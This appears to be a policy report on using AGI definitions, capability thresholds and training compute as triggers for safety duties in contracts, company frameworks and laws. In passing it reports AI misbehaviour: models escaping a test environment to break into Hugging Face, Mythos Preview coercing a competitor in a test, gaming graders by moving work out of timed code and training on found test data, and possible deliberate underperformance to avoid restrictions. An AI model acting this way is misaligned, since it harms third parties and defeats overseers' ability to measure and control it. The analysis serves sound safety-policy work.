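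Random programs still have one advantage over games designed by hand, which is that testers can generate new ones without limit, so no developer can train a system on all the answers. Testers could publish several quite different reference machines, run the same systems on each, and call one system better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. Legg and Veness's simpler agents might well keep their order under such a test, but two leading language models might easily swap places from one machine to the next. The testers would also need to test many people to establish a human-level score, and to choose environments in which people do better than Q-learning.

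## What contracts, company policies and laws use as triggers

A trigger is a stated condition that brings an obligation into force once it is met. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety policy, which requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. Two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. His statement triggered no known obligation, although six months earlier a formal declaration of AGI could have changed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

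### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter promises to help a rival that gets close to AGI first, because OpenAI was concerned that a race late in development would leave too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Because this trigger is a forecast, it could take effect while precautions are still useful. But forecasts differ, and so do the definitions of AGI behind them. Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 falls just short of the charter's better-than-even threshold, and minimal AGI is a lower standard than the charter's definition. Under the charter, OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman believes, no rival can get close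 before it does, so the promise no longer applies.

The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise to stop competing in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not repeat it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation could happen before or after AGI, but he does not state what would trigger it or promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

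### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made the division of money and intellectual property depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

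The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to check than superiority at "most economically valuable work", although the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, which someone might still have had to forecast. The test was also a poor measure of general intelligence, because a narrow system might have passed by dominating online advertising, and competition might have kept prices too low for a very general system to pass.

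Until October 2025 OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, according to TechRadar. It had a financial reason to do so, since AGI would free it from obligations to Microsoft. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The company did not name the experts or specify the test they would use.

| Term of the contract | Before the panel verified AGI | After the panel verified AGI | Terms announced in April 2026 |
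|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Continue | End | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Continue until 2030 at the latest | End | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032, but exclusivity ends | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | Exclusivity ends | On any cloud service |

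Safety was a minor part of the 2025 terms. Microsoft's license covered models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set those limits far above the size of the leading systems of the time.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The announcement alone leaves some doubt, because it mentions neither research methods nor AGI. But in September, according to a report that Siegler quotes, Brockman said that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

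### Dangerous abilities in company safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are specific dangerous abilities that trigger safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks abilities whose danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

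OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each area, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it, because a model can cause harm from inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

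OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. Evaluators still have to decide how many systems are "many" and which targets count as well protected.

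OpenAI placed Astra at Critical based on several kinds of evidence rather than a single score. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included them, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking that test. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

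The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and add monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face breach, before it decided that Astra met the threshold.

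A company can change such a policy while it is in use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

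### Automated AI research as a threshold

The thresholds closest to general ability concern AI research, which requires planning, programming, judgment and learning from failed experiments. A system that could do this research without people might speed up the development of its successors. All three companies have defined such a threshold, and the table compares the thresholds in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

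| Company | Threshold | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic | AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
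| Google DeepMind | AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost | Stronger protection against theft, and a safety review before public release or large-scale internal use |

These thresholds use human baselines, as the AGI frameworks do, but the baselines differ widely. One AI system could replace a new employee at Anthropic long before it could replace a whole team at Google. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that relies more on published risk reports and less on a promise to hold back a model unilaterally.

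OpenAI's second test would also give a late warning. Its example of a fifth of the usual time is about four weeks per generation of models, and that pace must last "several months". If that means four months, OpenAI would have built roughly four new generations before the test was met. The first test, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give an earlier warning.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. It also points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI was therefore the only one checking whether it should stop its own development. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 shows that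 outside evaluation is possible.

### Laws in the European Union, California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly used quantities that are easier to count, especially training compute, which they express as a number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act but far below the one in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) or New York's RAISE Act.

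| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
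| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these triggers requires a finding that a system is an AGI, but the EU law does refer to generality. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The law treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

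Exceeding the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. The AI Act lists other criteria for these decisions, including benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, access to tools and the number of users. Several resemble what the AGI frameworks grade, although the Act does not combine them into a score.

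SB 53 also names specific dangers, which determine what developers must assess and report. Compute determines which developers must do so. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

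New York's legislature originally wanted its bill to cover developers based on how much they spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including by adopting the revenue test.

### US federal policy and definitions of superintelligence

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. When Astra came out, Brockman said the government had reviewed it and asked for no changes. But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the framework expressly disclaims any power to approve releases in advance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Neither the US nor the EU therefore has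 a general rule requiring developers to wait for its approval before a launch.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Developers cannot plan for it as they can for a published threshold, because they do not know in advance what will trigger it.

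US federal legislation has mentioned AGI and superintelligence, but not as triggers. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including technology that could lead to AGI, but put no duty on AI companies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The second condition is close to common definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform everyone, so the bill's definition requires considerably less general ability.

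This bill would apply to developers based on training compute, not superintelligence. It would require them to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing program before deployment. Officials would then study, among other things, how to prevent or control superintelligence. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Drafters chose compute largely because developers can estimate it before they start training, while a test of ability requires a trained model. Test results may also depend on who runs the test, whereas two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same compute figure. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, and the AI Act's preamble describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability.

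The revenue test has a separate purpose, which is to spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance. But it would also spare a well-funded laboratory that trained a powerful model and had no product to sell. SB 53 would still require such a laboratory to report incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

The main weakness of compute as a trigger is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the compute needed halved every eight months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in 16 months by one that takes 10²⁵, which would not exceed the EU threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers of unremarkable models would also exceed the threshold. Lawmakers can adjust it, and the AI Act lets the Commission do so, but they would have to keep adjusting it.

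Training compute also excludes the computation done when people use a model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, with no additional training. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which may transfer much of the large model's ability using a fraction of the compute. Nor does training compute indicate which dangers a model poses. Two models trained with the same number of operations could differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses if one developer had removed that material from the training data.

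California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on compute and training cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but imposed lighter duties. It also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027, which partly addresses the problem of the threshold becoming outdated.

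In November 2026, OpenAI made two proposals that would make safety rules depend more on general ability. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to inform shared safety standards.

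Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the reciprocals is 64 and the perplexity is the cube root of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity also measures how far the model could compress the text, because a token with a probability of 1/4 takes two bits to store and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

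Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations does not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz agrees that perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure.

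Regulators would have to solve some practical problems before they could use Pachocki's measure. Perplexities are comparable only if every developer tests on the same text, divides it into the same units, and has not trained on it. The measure also applies to the base model, before the further training that teaches it to reason at length and use tools. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer system, the kind of ability that brought Astra's safeguards into force.

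## How well each framework would work as a trigger

A grade that triggers safety obligations must come early enough for people to act on it and withstand pressure from companies that would gain or lose money when the obligations begin.

### What a trigger needs

Training compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it early and it tends to rise with capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that compute is hard to reduce without making the model worse, and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without revealing the model's design.

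Similar reasoning suggests five requirements for a trigger based on AGI:

- Outsiders can measure it without taking the company's word.
- It takes effect before the harm, while safeguards can still help.
- It rises and falls with the danger.
- Companies cannot easily push the result up or down.
- Different graders get the same answer.

These requirements conflict. Heim and Koessler think capability tests and risk estimates indicate danger better than compute does, but are much harder to carry out, especially early in development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

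The table applies the requirements to the frameworks as they stood in December 2026.

| Framework | Outsiders can measure it | Early enough | Tracks danger | Resists gaming | Graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance levels | Not yet, without agreed tasks or a pass mark | Only if no dangerous ability comes first | Loosely | Depends on who controls the task list | No |
| Autonomy levels | Only with the company's records | Yes, if the rule applies before anyone grants the autonomy | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
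| AGI Score | Mostly | Only if no dangerous ability comes first | Loosely | Partly, since graders can reword questions | Perhaps to within several points |
| Percentile profiles | Yes, once a human sample takes the tests | Only if no dangerous ability comes first | Loosely | Fairly well, with hidden tasks and outside audits | Mostly, apart from sampling error |
| Universal intelligence | No | No | No | Poorly, since the choice of reference machine can change the ranking | Only on the same machine |

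Although percentile profiles would be the best measuring instrument of the five, they track danger no better than the AGI Score does. More careful testing can reduce disagreement between graders, but a test of general ability still doesn't measure how much damage a system could do.

Unlike the other frameworks, autonomy levels describe what a system is allowed to do. A company finds out what its model can do only after training it, but it decides in advance whether an agent may spend money or change software without approval. A rule can therefore require safeguards before that decision takes effect. But a company could keep an agent at a lower level on paper by having an employee approve every action without reading it.

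### Dangerous abilities that can come before AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or other critical infrastructure. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research and development without people and produce much more advanced systems. None of these necessarily requires all ten abilities in the AGI Score, since a system might break into a power company without being able to hear or to remember earlier conversations.

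A system below the AGI line can warrant safeguards. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic found in its safety report that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

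The simulation was easier than many real attacks because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access.

Nobody appears to have calculated an AGI Score for Mythos Preview, but without other software it could have scored at most 94%. It outputs only text, so it would lose the 3 points for voice and the 3 for generating images and video. Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Staff said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks and at checking its own work.

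Anthropic nevertheless withheld the model from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. A rule that applied only once AGI was reached would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it either. The case therefore also counts against relying entirely on thresholds written in advance.

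Better grading would not have solved the problem, because the AGI Score does not test hacking. Two versions of a model that differed only in how well they could break into computers would get the same score.

### Risks at each performance level

Morris and colleagues expect mainly misuse below the Expert level, job losses at the Expert level, and extreme risks, such as AI deceiving its human operators, at higher levels. They also warn that international relations could become unstable if AI moves through the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can respond. For example, the first country to build superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

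Their ordering is useful for thinking about which kinds of harm to expect, but it would be a poor basis for scheduling safeguards. If regulators saved the strictest safeguards for the Exceptional level, they would miss severe misuse of a less general system. Morris and colleagues observe that the order in which a system acquires its skills matters. A system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous, whatever its overall level.

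"Levels of AGI" suggests including test items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels in any AGI benchmark. Anthropic modeled these levels on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms, and each one paired dangerous abilities with protective measures. Graders who placed a system in the paper's matrix would also learn which protections it needed. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using the term "AI Safety Level" for its capability thresholds, though it still uses it for groups of protections, so new test items would have to match the current thresholds directly.

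This would make the benchmark more useful for safety, but mainly because of the added items. If a system passes the items on biological weapons, regulators already have a reason to require protection, and learning that it is also a Competent AGI adds little.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that putting dangerous abilities in a benchmark is controversial. They lean toward including these abilities, in isolated test environments, because most of them also have good uses. But if the tests were public, malicious developers could use them to train more dangerous systems.

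### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A high grade also gives no information about a system's propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines as what the system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

Two systems with equal capabilities can behave differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance.

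Propensities also need a different kind of scale from abilities. Having more ability than a task requires usually does no harm, but a financial adviser with too little risk aversion may lose a client's savings, and one with too much may never invest them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore uses a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a range of suitable values instead of a single minimum.

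A capable system can be unsafe even if it has a strong tendency to follow instructions. The person giving the instructions may want to cause harm, or may mean well but set a goal without foreseeing how the system will pursue it. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes an internal test in which Mythos Preview acted as a ruthless business operator. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control prices. Such tactics might serve the owner's goal of making money in a way the owner would never have approved.

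Rare failures matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures, but warned that its occasional misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. Suppose an older model does something harmful in 1 of 10,000 tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time. A newer model does so in 1 of 100,000 tasks but causes $1 million of damage each time. The expected damage per task rises from 10 cents to $10, even though the newer model misbehaves a tenth as often.

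*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that many safety-critical industries judge potential harm by its severity and likelihood in a specific setting, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are poorly suited to risks that performance does not reveal. Capability affects how severe the harm could be. To estimate how likely it is, graders would also need to know the system's propensities, who can use it and what it can access.

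### The best case for a general grade

A list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it. A rise in general ability might be a sign of others. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues argue that as a model's weakest abilities improve, dangerous spikes in ability become more likely. Planning a cyberattack or biological attack usually requires combining reasoning, technical knowledge and often programming. A system without major weaknesses could also carry out more of a long plan alone than a very uneven one, which would need people to do the parts it couldn't.

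Mythos Preview provides some support for this argument. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls the model's cybersecurity strength "a direct result" of its broader capability, because a model that understands complex software can also find the flaws in it. Signs of strong general ability during training also led Anthropic to review the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, a precaution it had never taken before.

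Anthropic has also turned a general grade into a formal alarm. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into one index. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the date and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.

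For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic used. The ratio was relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. It interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said it could not publish the details, but it shared more of them with outside reviewers.

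The index was useful as a general alarm because it gave Anthropic a good reason to investigate a possible change in the overall pace, which no single benchmark could have shown. But the range of ratios was wide, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. The alarm would also come late. Anthropic points out that progress up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor.

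A general grade also doesn't indicate which safeguards are needed. A model that is good at hacking may need a restricted release while software companies fix their products, and one that could help make a pathogen may need filters on biological questions. A sharp rise in general ability is therefore a reason to test more widely rather than to impose a fixed set of protections.

### Training to the test and underperforming on it

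A company may have an incentive to inflate a grade so that it can announce AGI, or to lower it to avoid new obligations.

Developers can raise a score by training on similar questions, and models sometimes find their own shortcuts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make a program run faster, and it moved the work to a part that the test did not time. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic checked the records and excluded these results. Hidden questions and careful review can catch much of this inflation.

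Low scores are harder to check, because a system can fail a test of an ability it has. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept getting further in simulated attacks as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. A company that set a much lower limit could truthfully report a worse result. Underestimates can also be accidental. Anthropic discovered that a software bug had restricted some models to a fifth of their context window during tests.

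A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognized a test and had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions. Hidden questions would not prevent this, since the model could deliberately get them wrong too. Graders could compare test results with the model's ordinary work, or pay outside experts to try to get the best performance from it. They could also set the trigger well below the level that worries them, to allow for ability the tests missed.

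Requiring a system to pass a threshold on every faculty protects against premature claims of AGI but makes a safety trigger easier to evade. If obligations began only when a system exceeded the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, a developer could avoid them indefinitely by leaving one faculty weak, perhaps by omitting speech or memory, while improving everything else.

### Who decides that a system has qualified

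*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI before anyone uses them to settle a claim. A reviewer rates each definition high, partial or low on five questions:

- Can the definition be turned into a test with a reproducible result?
- Does it require breadth?
- Does it state whether autonomy counts?
- Does it specify the comparison group or other standard?
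- Do results remain comparable when the rules change?

The reviewer separately records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies a result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rules. The reviewer deliberately doesn't combine these findings into a total score, because a total could hide a biased certifier behind a technically strong definition.

The paper rates DeepMind's performance levels high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the rest. It rates the AGI Score high on its test, breadth and comparison group, and partial on the other two criteria. The high rating for the test seems generous, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to reach different estimates. The paper justifies that rating by citing the standardized procedures of human testing. It does not rate percentile profiles or universal intelligence. A single author chose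 the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet checked whether other reviewers would agree.

The proposal's most useful feature for safety rules is that it records who certifies a result. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its own Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, when it decided that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the participants, but it did not do so.

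A company should not make the final decision on whether its own legal obligations have begun, although Anthropic may well have been right, and METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release. An outside certifier would need access to the model, the test records and perhaps confidential research, including evidence like that which Anthropic could not publish.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also distinguishes a public verdict on AGI from a rule meant to reduce risk. A verdict should rarely be positive by mistake, but a safety rule can accept false alarms in order to act early. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth its cost on average when the probability p of that loss satisfies

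p > C / L

A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. A panel deciding whether a company had built AGI would presumably want to be much more certain than that. One declaration therefore cannot work well both as a trigger for safeguards and as a ruling on whether a company has built AGI.

### A combined design

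Regulators could use each measure for the task it does best:

1. **A cheap filter selects models for testing.** Heim and Koessler recommend training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI, the group it wants independent auditors to examine, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Regulators could use either test or both.
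2. **A general profile tracks unexpected change.** A sharp rise would lead to wider testing, even if the system had not reached any named threshold.
3. **Specific dangerous abilities determine the safeguards.** *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers have to report an ability at a lower level than the one at which its risk becomes unacceptable, which would leave time to prepare.
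4. **Autonomy needs separate permission.** Before a company lets an agent act with less supervision, it would have to test the agent's propensities and limit what it can access.
5. **An independent body certifies the results.** Companies could appeal, and new rules would not change the meaning of earlier results.

Under this design, Mythos Preview would have passed the filter as one of the most capable models of its time. Its rapid general progress would have justified wider testing, and its hacking results could have triggered the restrictions that Anthropic adopted voluntarily.

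The filter could still miss a specialized model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some systems trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous despite poor general scores. A regulator could add a separate rule for, say, models trained on sensitive biological data, but would have to anticipate which kinds of data matter.

Thresholds for specific dangers are often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most remain qualitative, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that can "significantly help" a capable group make new chemical or biological weapons. The company admits that many models already meet this threshold if it is read very literally, because they make such groups more productive in general, and says it will probably revise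 the wording.

A number can make such a threshold clearer without removing the need for judgment. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview would help someone develop a biological weapon. It would have treated the ratings as a serious sign that the model had this ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. None did, and the median was 2. Another company could repeat this procedure, but its result would depend on which experts it chose.

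Tests also stop measuring progress once models reach the top scores. Mythos Preview did so on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff opinions. Propensity tests are even less developed, and no one has shown that a good result predicts safe behavior over months of unsupervised work.

Finally, a trigger protects people only from models built by the developers it covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a METR review of 12 companies' safety policies, which found capability thresholds in 9 of them and conditions for halting development in 8. If one company restricts a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the restriction may delay the harm by only a few months.
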